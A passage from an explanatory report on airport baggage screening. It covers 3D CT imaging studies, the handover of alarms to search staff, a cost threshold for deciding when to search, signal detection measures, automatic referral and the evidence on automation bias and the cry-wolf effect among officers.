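Turning the image takes some of those seconds. The best direct evidence on whether this helps the officer comes from checked baggage, where software flags suspicious bags and officers examine only those. In *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*, Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025) tested 51 professional officers in a simulator of this task. CASRA summarised the experiment for airports in July 2026.

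The researchers randomly assigned each officer to one of two displays. One showed a bag from two fixed angles, and the other let the officer rotate the bag and look at slices of it. Every officer checked 256 images of bags that ranged from tidy to very cluttered, and half of the images contained a bomb. The researchers deliberately kept image quality the same in both groups. *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2019) had earlier found roughly equal detection with 2D and 3D images, but its 3D images were of poorer quality, and the blur may have offset any benefit from rotation.

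When image quality was equal, the officers who had 3D images found more of the bombs. They did not raise significantly more false alarms, so they had not simply become more willing to reject bags. The benefit was especially valuable in cluttered bags, where items overlap most. None of these officers had used 3D images at work, so practice might increase the advantage.

The 3D images took longer to inspect. For bags with a bomb the difference was small and not statistically significant, but for cluttered harmless bags it was significant. At a real airport nearly every flagged bag is harmless, so the extra time would fall mostly on bags like these. CASRA argues that 3D screening is still more efficient overall because CT scanners raise fewer false alarms than older machines. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the scanners, and this experiment tested the officers. (CASRA's chairman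 is a co-author of the study, and the centre sells training simulators for CT scanners.)

It is less certain how far the result applies to a cabin bag image with a frame around a possible knife. The officers looked only for bombs, and half the bags had one. Using images of equal quality also favors CT, because CT scanners at checkpoints have lower resolution. On the other hand, 3D images helped with cluttered bags, and cabin bags with laptops left inside are cluttered in this way.

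Extra angles alone may help much less. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* describes an older experiment with a machine that offered several views and a moving image. Detection fell clearly when laptops stayed in the bags, and the moving image improved it only slightly, not enough to make up for the loss. With CT, officers can slice the image to remove whatever lies in front of an object, which may explain much of the difference between the two results, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

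### An ordinary case: the bag support

Suppose a wheeled cabin bag goes through a CT scanner with both kinds of software, and one alarm frame appears along its base. X-Ray Screener's *X-Ray Limitations* lists a bag's own handles, buckles, metal frame and wheels among the things that complicate an image.

The display shows that this is an object alarm, so clearing it from the image is possible. The officer isolates the marked region and sees a narrow metal strip about 20 centimetres long, enough like a blade to explain why software trained on knives reacted to it. The officer then turns the image and sees that the strip joins the bag's frame at both ends and has the same thickness all the way along, which suggests it is a support. If so, there should be a matching one on the other side of the bag. The officer checks and finds one of the same length in the same position.

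The officer checks the rest of the image and recognises everything in it: clothes, a charger and a wash bag. The officer clears the bag after about nine seconds, and the traveller never learns about the alarm.

When the same bag goes through a machine with two fixed views, other items overlap one end of the strip in both views, so the officer can't see whether it joins the frame. A support is still by far the most likely explanation, but the officer has not identified the object, and studying the image for 15 seconds will not change that. The officer sends the bag to search with a message such as "object alarm, thin metal strip, about 20 centimetres, along the base near the wheels, perhaps part of the bag, one end not visible". The search officer finds the support, checks that it accounts for the whole marked shape, and tells the officer at the screen.

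The same model of bag will probably set off the same alarm the next day. Recognising it will save time, but an officer who clears the frame because "it's always the support" has skipped the image check that made the first decision a good one.

### What the search officer needs to know

The message in the second version of the case contains more than the word "knife". According to X-Ray Screener's material, the officer should pinpoint the shape, size and location of the suspected threat and show it to the search officer on the monitor. Shape and size remain useful when the officer's guess about the object is wrong. A search officer told only "knife" may find a metal pen, assume it caused the alarm and close the bag, but one looking for a flat strip 20 centimetres long will notice that the pen doesn't match.

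Describing an item as "near the wheels" is safer than "on the left", because the bag may arrive at the search table the other way round and a CT image has no fixed left or right once the officer has turned it. The message should also include the alarm type and any second alarm, since an explosives alarm may call for a trace test even when the framed item looks exactly like cheese. These additions are inferences from how the alarms work, and the training material does not list them.

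Staff have several ways to share the image. *Method and apparatus for improving baggage screening examination*, a patent for screening equipment, describes an older routine in which the officer stops viewing images, calls out to the search staff and often brings one of them over to the monitor. Nobody examines the next bag in the meantime. Later equipment has a separate screen for the search officer. *Checkpoint Requirements and Planning Guide*, which the TSA issued to checkpoint designers in 2018, includes a station where an officer can recall the image of a bag that triggered an alarm while searching it. The guide places this station in the secondary screening area, a metre or so from the end of the lane, with a trace detector, a bottle scanner and a search table.

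The same guide plans for rooms where officers can view images remotely, preferably within about 30 metres of the checkpoint. An officer in one of these rooms can't point at a monitor for a colleague at the checkpoint, so the colleague has to rely entirely on the recalled image and the written or spoken description.

In checked baggage, the officer who checks the image and the one who searches the bag may never meet, and the owner isn't there to answer questions. Airport Improvement (2026) describes a system in which search staff scan the bag's tag to bring up its CT image before they search it. Officers also get more than one chance to clear a suspicious bag remotely before it reaches the search room. Staff have to handle fewer than 1% of the bags.

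IATA advises officers at cabin baggage checkpoints to match the bag to its owner, then search it in the owner's presence. The search officer removes the contents layer by layer until the bag is empty, and X-rays doubtful items separately. The owner gets the bag back only after passing the personal check as well.

Whether the owner should open the bag depends on what the image seems to show. X-Ray Screener's *Operating Procedures* recommends asking the owner to open it, partly to see whether the person seems familiar with the contents or becomes nervous. IATA also allows this, as long as the owner doesn't interfere with the search. This is sensible when the item may be a pair of scissors, but not when it is probably a gun. For a weapon, however, X-Ray Screener's *Hand Searching Baggage* recommends closing the bag, moving it out of the passenger's reach and discreetly calling a supervisor,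 who then calls the police. IATA adds that staff can keep the bag inside the X-ray machine. The officer at the screen therefore needs to tell the search officer what the image seems to show before anyone starts to open the bag, so that the search officer can choose between these responses.

### When a suspected explosive stops the process

An explosives alarm alone does not normally stop a lane. False alarms are so common that evacuating for every alarm would keep a checkpoint closed almost all the time.

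The process changes when an officer sees what appears to be a bomb in the image. Published sources give no exact threshold, but officers' performance suggests where it lies. A bomb has other parts besides the explosive, and trained officers recognise the combination well. The officers tested by Huegli and colleagues detected 90% to 93% of the bombs with the software's help, although the software marked only 75% of them. An officer who sees only a suspicious material has grounds to refer the bag, but should stop if the image shows what looks like a complete device.

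IATA tells staff not to touch a suspected explosive device and to follow the airline's procedure, and evacuation will be necessary. Keeping the bag in the X-ray machine is acceptable for a weapon but wrong for a bomb, because it hinders the explosives experts. If the officer recognises the device while the bag is still inside the machine, these two pieces of advice conflict, so staff need a local procedure that settles in advance whether to move the bag.

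A case at Washington Dulles airport shows the sequence in checked baggage. The scanning equipment flagged a bag, and the officer who viewed the image saw an obvious threat. A lead officer checked the image, agreed, and told him to stop screening. According to TSA, the lead officer then used the CT image to locate the object in the bag and notified a supervisor. She confirmed the threat and consulted a security manager and two explosives specialists. One of the specialists ran further tests and found that the object was an inert training aid made to resemble a Claymore anti-personnel mine.

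The software and the first three people were therefore right about what the object looked like, but only the specialist's tests could show that it was harmless. The case should not count as a false alarm, because the TSA bans realistic replicas of explosives from both cabin and checked bags. The order of events matters more than the number of people. The officers located the object from the image while the bag stayed shut, and each of them passed the decision upwards instead of opening the bag to check.

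When several people check an object in turn and each knows what the previous one concluded, the third "yes" adds less than the first. This did no harm at Dulles, because a specialist tested the object with different equipment at the end. If everyone in the chain had looked only at the same picture and agreed that the object was harmless, their conclusion would deserve less confidence.

### When the search finds nothing

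When a search finds no weapon, the search officer may still find a harmless object, such as the bag support, whose shape, size and position match the image. That resolves the alarm. If the search officer finds nothing that matches, the object in the image is still somewhere in the bag. The usual error is to close the bag at this point, which is tempting when a queue is waiting and the owner is impatient. This error would appear in the records as a search with no object listed.

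The Juneau case illustrates the better known problem, in which a good handover still does not lead straight to the object. The officer at the screen had described the item and pointed out its location, but the search officer looked for five to seven minutes without finding it. That is 20 to 28 times the 15 seconds that many airports allow for an image. He grew worried because he could not find what his colleague had seen, and called a supervisor.

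The staff then emptied the bag and X-rayed it again. If the suspicious shape is gone from the new image, the object is among the items they removed, which they can X-ray separately. If the shape is still there, the object is part of the bag or still inside it, with far less around it to obscure it. At Juneau the new image narrowed the search, and the search officer found a seven-inch knife. The police interviewed the passenger, who surrendered the knife and continued to the flight.

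The Juneau and Dulles cases can't show how often officers persist, because TSA published both as successes and an agency is unlikely to publicise a search that someone abandoned early. The steps agree with IATA's guidance, under which the search officer empties the bag, X-rays doubtful items alone and also examines the empty bag if its weight seems wrong. A sensible extra step, before the supervisor decides, would be to call the officer from the screen to look at the bag or to display the first image beside the second.

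X-Ray Screener's material requires the search officer to tell the officer at the screen what the object was, whatever the search finds. This takes a few seconds and is easy to skip on a busy lane, but it is one of the few chances the screen officer has to learn whether a judgement was right, because bags that officer clears go back to their owners without another check.

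## When to clear an alarm and when to search

An officer should often search a bag that is probably harmless, because an unnecessary search takes only a few minutes, while clearing a real threat can be much worse and nobody corrects the mistake. The worse a missed threat would be compared with an unnecessary search, the less likely a threat needs to be to justify searching. A short calculation gives the exact threshold.

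### The threshold

Let *c* be the cost of searching a harmless bag and *L* the cost of missing a prohibited item, in the same units. Let *q* be the probability that this particular bag contains an item, given the alarm and everything the officer can see. Clearing the bag costs *qL* on average, because with probability *q* an item gets through. Searching it costs (1 − *q*)*c* on average, because with probability 1 − *q* the search was unnecessary. (This treats a search that finds something as free, and assumes that a search always finds the item if there is one.) Searching is cheaper when (1 − *q*)*c* is less than *qL*, which rearranges to

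*q* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a miss is as bad as 100 unneeded searches, the officer should search any bag with more than about a 1% chance of containing a prohibited item. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 unneeded searches, the threshold drops to 0.1%. Only the ratio of the harm from a miss (*L*) to the burden of an unneeded search (*c*) matters, so a regulator has to decide how many harmless bags it would open to stop one knife, but can do so without putting a monetary value on a miss.

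That number should differ between items. *L* is an average over everyone who carries the item. Many travellers with pocket knives or scissors forgot they had them and would never have taken them out during the flight, but hardly anyone packs a bomb by mistake. A single ratio for all alarms would therefore be too strict for scissors or far too lax for bombs.

### Ten thousand bags

The example below is illustrative. The software's error rates are realistic, but the prevalence and the officer's performance are hypothetical.

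Suppose 20 of 10,000 bags contain a prohibited item, and the software has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It raises 18 true alarms and 499 false ones, so its PPV is 3.5%. If nobody looked at the images, the airport should search all 517 bags, whether a miss is as bad as 100 searches or 1,000, because 3.5% is above both thresholds.

Suppose an officer now looks at each alarm and clears 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. The search staff handle about 67 bags instead of 517, and about a quarter of those 67 contain an item. The officer also clears 0.9 items by mistake, or nine in every 100,000 bags. Each of the 450 cleared bags has a 0.2% chance of containing an item. If missing an item is as bad as 100 searches, the threshold for searching is 1%, so the officer was right to clear them. If missing an item is as bad as 1,000 searches, the threshold is 0.1%, and the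 officer should have sent all 450 to the search table.

Adding up the costs gives the same answer. Searching every alarm costs 499 unneeded searches. With the officer's check there are only 50, plus the cost of 0.9 missed items. If a miss costs 100 searches, the total is 140 and the officer's check is clearly better. At 1,000, the total is 950 and searching every alarm is better. The two arrangements break even at about 500, which is the number of searches the officer saves for each item lost. (The two items that the software failed to mark don't affect the comparison, because they are the same in both arrangements.)

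The officer in this example stops 95% of the true alarms, but that isn't good enough at the higher level of harm assumed for a miss.

In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2015) works through a similar hypothetical case for air cargo. The software has the same error rates, but 1% of the items are threats, so the PPV is 15%. A second, more complex system checks everything that set off the first. It cuts the false alarms from 500 to 25 and the true alarms from 90 to 88, which raises the PPV to 78%. The second system removes about 240 false alarms for each additional threat it misses. Cazares notes that whether this is worthwhile depends on a frank assessment of the consequences of each kind of error.

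The second system in the cargo example may measure something the first one could not. An officer at a screen, by contrast, has only the image that the software has already analysed, so there is less reason to expect so few mistakes. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) measured real clearance rates that can be compared with the hypothetical 5%. They tested 98 professional officers, about a third of whom worked without software as a comparison group. The others each saw 384 images, which included 12 true and 34 false explosives alarms. These officers cleared 87% of the false alarms and 42% of the true ones with the easier images, and 92% and 54% with the harder images.

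Those officers would do badly in the lane with 517 alarms. They would avoid 434 to 459 unneeded searches but miss 7 to 10 of the 18 marked items, saving only about 50 searches per missed item. Searching every alarm would be better even if missing an item were only as bad as making 100 unneeded searches.

But the researchers had chosen bombs that were especially hard to recognise, and officers did much better with more typical bombs in the 2025 experiment by Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues. A wrong clearance rate of 5% is plausible when officers can recognise the item, but far too optimistic otherwise.

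### What moves the break-even point

The break-even point follows from four things: how rare the items are, how often the software is wrong, and what shares of the false and true alarms the officer clears. With prevalence *p*, hit rate *H* and false alarm rate *F* as before, and with *a* and *b* for the shares of false and true alarms that the officer clears, the officer's check is worthwhile as long as

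*L* / *c* < (1 − *p*)*Fa* / (*pHb*).

The table changes one number of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | True and false alarms | PPV | Searches after the officer's check | Items wrongly cleared | Break-even cost of a miss, in searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 and 499 | 3.5% | 67 | 0.9 | 499 |
| False alarm rate 1% | 18 and 100 | 15% | 27 | 0.9 | 100 |
| False alarm rate 20% | 18 and 1,996 | 0.9% | 217 | 0.9 | 1,996 |
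| 2 items in 10,000 bags | 1.8 and 500 | 0.4% | 52 | 0.09 | 4,999 |
| 200 items in 10,000 bags | 180 and 490 | 27% | 220 | 9 | 49 |
| Officer clears 50% of true alarms | 18 and 499 | 3.5% | 59 | 9 | 50 |

More false alarms strengthen the case for the officer's check, because it can prevent more needless searches. If the false alarm rate is 20% and one miss counts as much as 100 needless searches, searching every alarm would be worse than ignoring every alarm. Searching them all would lead to 1,996 needless searches, while ignoring them all would lead to 18 misses, which count as 1,800. The officer's skill matters just as much. An officer who clears half the true alarms produces fewer searches than the one in the original example, so a supervisor who looked only at the length of the search queue would prefer the worse officer.

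Clearing also looks better when the item is rare, because each clearance is less likely to let one through. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, the same officer would break even if a miss cost as much as about a million searches. At a few dollars a search, that is a few million dollars, far less than the cost of losing an aircraft with its passengers, so every alarm should go to search. At one bag in a billion, the break-even point is a few billion dollars, and the right choice is no longer obvious. These numbers are hard to use because nobody can estimate the prevalence of bombs well from a handful of real cases, and it might rise if attackers learned that officers cleared most alarms.

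Assuming that a search always finds the item overstates the value of searching. If a search finds a fraction *s* of the items, the threshold becomes *c* / (*c* + *sL*). With *s* at 80%, a miss considered as bad as 1,000 searches should count as only 800, because a fifth of the items would have got through even with a search. The search at Juneau could easily have missed the knife.

The fraction *s* may also depend on whether an officer checks alarms before bags are searched. Searching all 517 bags finds 18 items if the staff never miss one. After the officer's check, the 67 remaining bags contain 17.1 items, 5% fewer. If having to open nearly eight times as many bags makes staff miss slightly more than 5% of the items, automatic referral finds fewer items and costs more. An airport should test whether searches deteriorate like this before it sends every alarm to the search table without adding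 staff there.

### Skill and willingness to search

An officer who clears few true alarms may be good at reading images, or may refer almost every bag for search. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two explanations. Each image gives the officer some amount of evidence for a threat. Bags that contain a threat produce more evidence on average, but the ranges overlap because some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones. The officer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and refers a bag for search if the evidence exceeds it.

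Sensitivity is how far apart the two ranges lie, which determines how well the officer can tell the two kinds of bag apart. The criterion reflects how willing the officer is to say "search". Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms at the same sensitivity. A new instruction can move the criterion within a day, but sensitivity improves only with changes such as training or clearer images. The threshold *c* / (*c* + *L*) is a rule for placing the criterion, and it can't make up for poor sensitivity.

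Sterchi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that deliberately changed officers' criterion for clearing a bag. Thirty-one professional officers inspected 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. They judged half of the images as they would at work and, for the rest, were told to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten officers who barely changed how often they referred bags. Among the other 21, the hit rate rose from 79% to 90% for items familiar from training and from 58% to 71% for unfamiliar items, while the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Eye tracking found no significant change in how often officers looked at the prohibited item, which suggests that the instruction changed their decisions rather than improving their search.

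The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* and *F* are now the officer's own hit and false alarm rates, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If only the criterion had moved, *d′* should have stayed the same. For familiar items it fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if the stricter instruction had made the officers worse at reading images.

The likely reason is that *d′* assumes the evidence varies equally in both kinds of bag. Prohibited items differ a lot in how hard they are to recognise, so bags that contain one probably vary more. Sterchi and colleagues therefore also calculated

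*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *r*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *r* × *z*(*F*)],

where *r* is the spread of the evidence in harmless bags divided by the spread in bags with an item. With *r* at 0.6, a value from earlier studies, *d*ₐ stayed almost constant, at 2.03 and 2.08. Anyone who ranks officers or compares screening arrangements by *d′* alone risks marking down the cautious ones for being cautious.

The stricter instruction closely resembles the advice to refer anything the officer can't positively identify, so the experiment also gives an idea of how many extra searches that advice would require. If officers applied it to all 10,000 bags in the example, a change of the same size would produce about 1,600 more searches and find 2.2 more items, or more than 700 searches for each. If they applied it only to the 517 bags with an alarm, it would produce about 80 more searches and find two more items, or 40 for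 each. The alarm has already raised the chance of an item from 0.2% to 3.5%, so insisting on identification finds far more items per extra search inside the frame than elsewhere.

Officers also took longer under the stricter instruction, averaging 11.2 seconds to clear a harmless bag correctly, compared with 6.8 seconds normally. The benefit depends on the officer, too. Sterchi's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, which includes this work, reports that officers who were good at recognising everyday objects detected more of the unfamiliar threats when told to be stricter. For anyone writing rules, it is at least as important that ten officers, nearly a third of the group, hardly changed what they did after a clear instruction to search more.

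### When officers could not overrule the alarm

Automatic referral avoids that problem because it sends every bag with an alarm to search, whatever the officer's criterion. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested whether automatic referral detects more explosives. Their two experiments covered screening with no EDS, EDS with on-screen resolution, and EDS with automatic referral. The participants were professional officers from two international airports, who differed in experience and familiarity with automated aids.

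Experienced officers were good at detecting complete bombs without EDS, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives, which have no detonator or wires to recognise. It substantially improved detection of both kinds of threat by officers with less than a year in the job. Automatic referral gave the best detection by officer and software together, ahead of on-screen resolution and no software. It also produced slightly more false alarms overall, but the researchers thought an airport could still handle them and recommended that airports and regulators consider automatic referral.

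Sterchi, a co-author, later summarised the result more strictly, saying that EDS increased detection of bare explosives only when officers could not overrule the alarm. The two accounts are compatible if the gains for bare explosives came from the automatic referral condition. If so, letting officers overrule these alarms removed all of the software's benefit for the material it is best at finding.

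This makes sense, because an officer who looks at a uniform block of organic matter knows little beyond the fact that most such blocks are food. The PPV already includes that fact, so it can't justify a clearance by itself. Hügli and colleagues found something consistent with this when they compared three EDS machines, all with on-screen resolution. A reliable machine increased detection when officers did poorly without help, but added little when they already did well.

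### What the search table can handle

Whether a few more false alarms are acceptable depends on how many bags the lane can search. Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016) studied this in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*. They used a discrete event simulation of a checkpoint, a computer model that follows bags from one step to the next and lets queues build up. The model's settings came from an experiment with officers and an analysis of the work at a checkpoint.

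The simulation described in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) covered three groups of officers with different experience, 15 false alarm rates for the EDS plus a baseline without EDS, and three durations for resolving an alarm with a trace test at the recheck station. The researchers simulated 192 conditions for 200 hours each, or 38,400 hours of screening. CASRA estimates that a live trial of the same size would occupy one checkpoint for about six years.

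According to Sterchi's summary, throughput fell as the false alarm rate of the EDS rose. Throughput was higher when alarms were resolved quickly and when officers caused few false alarms of their own. An airport that searches every alarm can therefore recover some of the lost throughput by making the searches faster. For example, a trace test that settles most alarms without unpacking the bag would lower *c* for every alarm.

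A high false alarm rate can create more searches than one officer can handle. Suppose a lane scans 200 bags an hour and each search takes two minutes. At a false alarm rate of 5%, there are 10 false alarms an hour, which take the search officer 20 minutes. At 20%, there are 40, which would take 80 minutes, so bags pile up until the belt stops or a second search officer arrives. When one officer can keep up, an extra search delays hardly anyone except the bag's owner.

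The cost *c* is therefore low when the search table is idle and jumps when there is a backlog. If officers applied the threshold literally, they would clear more doubtful bags during the morning rush, although those bags are no less likely to contain a weapon. It would be safer to staff the search table for the rush and keep the threshold where it was.

### Choosing an arrangement as false alarms fall

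The evidence for automatic referral is strongest for explosives alarms. A missed bomb is catastrophic, an officer's second look adds little when the threat is only bare explosive material, and automatic referral works even with officers who would ignore an instruction to be stricter. EU law already requires a further check for most of these alarms. In the 2022 experiment, officers using the software caught fewer bombs than the software had marked on its own, so Huegli and colleagues want a second search after every such alarm.

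Clearing an alarm on screen makes more sense when the officer can identify the framed object. If it is plainly a zip, *q* is close to zero and a search would be a waste. Clearing such bags on screen also leaves the search staff with fewer bags and more time for each. A search is the better choice when the alarm is on an area that the X-rays could not penetrate, because nothing in the image could lower *q*.

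A fixed procedure might also make officers' clearances more reliable. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, evaluated such a protocol for checked bags and saw potential for better detection with 3D images. However, they measured detection with *d′*, which can rise because officers become less willing to refer bags.

Checkpoints can combine arrangements. A National Academies committee describes how US airports screen checked bags in stages. The scanner clears some bags immediately, officers clear others under the on-screen protocol, and the rest go to an inspection room. By counting the bags cleared at each stage, the TSA can calculate the share of all alarms that officers clear. The share of those cleared alarms that were true is more important, but to measure it the TSA needs test images or covert tests with known threats.

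Falling false alarm rates weaken the case for on-screen resolution. Airports and manufacturers told Huegli and colleagues in 2020 that CT-based EDS could soon have a false alarm rate below 5%, which would be lower than that of two-view machines. In the example with 10,000 bags, the officer avoids about 1,800 unneeded searches at a false alarm rate of 20%, 450 at 5% and 90 at 1%, while the loss stays at 0.9 items at all three rates. Better software may also remove the easiest false alarms first, leaving officers with those that are harder to clear.

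The number of alarms could stay high for two reasons. Manufacturers can use better software to catch more threats rather than to reduce false alarms. Also, a lane with both EDS and APID gets false alarms from each. If both have a false alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, almost 10% of harmless bags will trigger at least one false alarm. An airport should therefore use the combined rate in its own lanes, which may be well above the rate advertised for either system.

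Officers may also have less to add as the software improves. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested this in a simulated subway checkpoint with knives, guns, scissors and cutters. When the software was right 70% of the time, people working with a simple "danger" or "safe" alarm had a *d′* about 70% higher than the software alone. The gain fell to 41% at 80% accuracy and 11% at 90%.

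The experiment was small, with 18 students and only six at each level of reliability, and it relied on *d′*. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the software, which may make people look more useful than they are. Even so, the decline is to be expected. Once the software is about as good as the officer, a general feeling that the framed object looks harmless is weak grounds for overruling it, though an image that clearly shows what the object is still gives the officer good grounds.

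## Following and ignoring alarms: the evidence on automation bias

An officer judging an object the software has marked can make two opposite mistakes. The officer may confirm a false alarm because the software raised it, which psychologists treat as a form of automation bias. Or the officer may dismiss a true alarm because so many earlier ones were false, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. In experiments with airport officers, the cry-wolf effect has been the more serious problem with marked objects, but the EU's AI Act warns only about automation bias.

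Confirming a false alarm leads to a few minutes of unnecessary searching, while dismissing a true alarm lets the item through. Officers may learn from the search that an alarm they confirmed was false, but outside tests they almost never find out that an alarm they dismissed was true. A conscientious officer can therefore work for years and learn from experience only that alarms are usually wrong.

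### Compliance, reliance and complacency

Researchers studied these mistakes in cockpits and control rooms long before airports had software that recognises knives. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on unreliable automation "misuse" and under-reliance on reliable automation "disuse". *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on people who answer questions together with a computer, uses these as its basic terms.

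In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues distinguished compliance with alarms from reliance, which is how often the officer accepts the absence of an alarm. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, while a high hit rate encourages reliance, because an officer who rarely sees the software miss anything has little reason to look for misses. Checkpoints have both frequent false alarms and a high hit rate, so the same officer may trust the software too much when it gives no alarm and too little when it does.

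Complacency is a related but narrower idea. A complacent officer monitors the software poorly, out of inattention or fatigue, and accepts its alarms without checking them. Automation bias also includes officers who pay attention but use the software's output as a shortcut instead of their own judgement.

Researchers can't tell from a compliance rate alone whether an officer has any of these problems. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are right. An officer who reads every image perfectly confirms those 30, so compliance is 30%. An officer who picks 30 alarms at random also complies with 30%, but catches only about 9 of the 30 items and sends about 21 harmless bags to search. To tell these two officers apart, researchers have to count responses to true and false alarms separately.

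### Half the true alarms dismissed

Hügli and colleagues (2020) tested 122 officers in a simulator. The officers looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, and software marked possible explosives. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes the three versions of the software that the researchers compared:

- A version typical of current two-view machines had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and about 30% of its alarms were right.
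- A version with fewer false alarms had a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and about half of its alarms were right.
- A version that imitated switching the software on for only a quarter of the bags had a hit rate of 21% and a false alarm rate of 5%. About 30% of its alarms were right.

Officers complied with 28%, 48% and 32% of the alarms respectively. The first and last versions had the same PPV, and officers complied with their alarms at similar rates, even though one version raised false alarms on four times as large a share of harmless bags as the other. Officers apparently react much more to the share of alarms that are false than to how often alarms occur.

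Some of the increase to 48% would have happened even if the officers' habits hadn't changed, because more of the alarms were right. An officer who always confirms 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones will comply with 28% of alarms when 30% of them are right, and with 40% when half are. Compliance in the experiment rose by more than that, so the officers probably did become more willing to act on alarms, but not by the full 20 points.

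With the typical version, officers ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so officers and software together found fewer of these explosives than the software alone had marked. Officers did much better with complete bombs, finding 79% to 88% of them across the three versions, even where the software marked only 21%. They were also more confident about bombs and more willing to comply with alarms on them. When an alarm frames something the officer can recognise, it confirms a suspicion. When it frames a uniform block, the officer has only the alarm to go on, and after many false alarms that is often not enough to persuade them.

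The officers complied more with true alarms than with false ones. They cleared most of the false alarms, so the typical version led to hardly more unneeded searches than the two versions with a 5% false alarm rate. CASRA calls this an efficiency advantage of the cry-wolf effect. That is fair when it comes to the queue, but because of the same scepticism, officers let through about half of the marked bare explosives.

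CASRA advises sending every marked bag to a second screening when the PPV, the share of alarms that are correct, is below 50%. At a real checkpoint, the PPV for explosives alarms is below 50%, so the advice covers all of them.

### Harder images and more dismissals

In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested whether officers dismiss more true alarms when images are harder and more cluttered. They told the officers how often the software was right and let them practise on 56 images with feedback, so unfamiliarity with the software can't easily explain the results. The software had a hit rate of 75%, a false alarm rate of 9% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 26%, meaning that 26% of its alarms were correct.

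Officers dismissed 42% of the true alarms with the easier images and 54% with the harder ones. In one session, the average officer wrongly dismissed five to seven of the 12 true alarms and wrongly confirmed three or four of the 34 false ones. With the easier images, officers who had the software still found more bombs than officers without it.

The researchers argue that officers dismissed alarms because they could not recognise true ones in cluttered images and still experienced many false ones. The averages only partly fit this explanation. For the marked images alone, sensitivity is almost the same when measured by *d′* (1.33 and 1.31), but falls from 1.06 to 0.90 when measured by *d*ₐ. Much of the change therefore seems to come from officers being less willing to say "search" when a cluttered image had a frame. These are rough calculations from group averages, with only 12 true alarms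 per officer, but they suggest that clearer instructions could recover some of the dismissed alarms.

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared in the experiment that Huegli and colleagues published in 2025. Its 99 officers found 90% to 93% of the bombs, and the software marked 75% of them. Even if every bomb the officers missed was a marked one, they dismissed at most about 13% of the true alarms. The bombs were more typical than those in the 2022 experiment, and 60% of the alarms were right instead of 26%. Because both changed at once, comparing the two experiments can't show which mattered more. The 2020 study suggests that both matter, since compliance in that study depended on the kind of explosive and on the share of alarms that were right.

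### Do officers obey false alarms?

If officers were prone to automation bias, a false frame should make them send a harmless bag to search. In the 2022 data, officers rejected 13% of the falsely marked harmless images and about 9% of the unmarked ones when the images were easier, and 8% and 3% when they were harder. False frames were associated with only about four or five more rejections per 100 images. The effect of the frames themselves may be even smaller, because the researchers put them all on images with electronic devices, which may have looked more suspicious anyway.

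In the same experiment, officers who had the software raised nearly twice as many false alarms of their own on the easier images as officers without it. Automation bias could have led officers to obey false frames, but this can explain only a small part of the increase, because only 34 of the 336 harmless images had a frame. At the rates above, an officer would wrongly reject about 4 images with a frame and about 27 without one. Perhaps the software made officers more suspicious of every image, or the groups differed by chance.

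The 2025 experiment also provides an unplanned test of whether officers obey false frames. One group saw 32 false frames on harmless bags. Another group saw none on harmless bags, because all its wrong frames were on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. If officers had obeyed every frame, the first group's false alarm rate would have been about eight percentage points higher. Huegli and colleagues expected a difference but found no significant one. The test isn't sensitive enough to rule out a mild bias, since obeying a quarter of the false frames would have added only two points.

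Officers complied much more often with true alarms than with false ones, which rules out blind acceptance. The researchers also conclude that officers process alarms actively, which "speaks against complacency". This goes slightly too far, because an officer who ignored the frames and read each image well would also reject bombs more often than harmless bags, producing the same pattern. The researchers add that officers cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct, so the study doesn't show what they would do if nearly all alarms were correct.

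These experiments give little support to the claim that professional officers tend to confirm false alarms. Officers may still rely too much on the software when it fails to mark a threat, by treating the absence of a frame as a sign that the bag is safe.

General research contradicts this less clearly than its reputation suggests. A systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues (2025), cited in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance when people worked with AI, although this depended heavily on context. Other studies find both mistakes in the same people. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users rated their trust in an AI adviser while working with it. Over-reliance was highest at trust levels of 9 and 10, and under-reliance was highest at levels below 5. Trust correlated strongly with both over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78) and under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90),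 but these correlations are based on averages at each trust level, which hide much of the variation between individual decisions.

Rules or training that warn officers only against trusting the software too much could therefore do harm, because some officers may respond by dismissing more true alarms.

### Experienced officers and beginners

Most participants in general research on automation bias are not professionals at the task. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues compared 30 certified officers, who had up to three years' experience, with 31 students who had never screened a bag. They later excluded one student. The software marked guns and knives, so this is one of the few studies of APID-type alarms.

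All participants inspected 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had software that was right 75% of the time. It never missed a weapon but sometimes marked a harmless bag or the wrong object. Participants could choose a frame around the object, a general warning about the bag, or no help.

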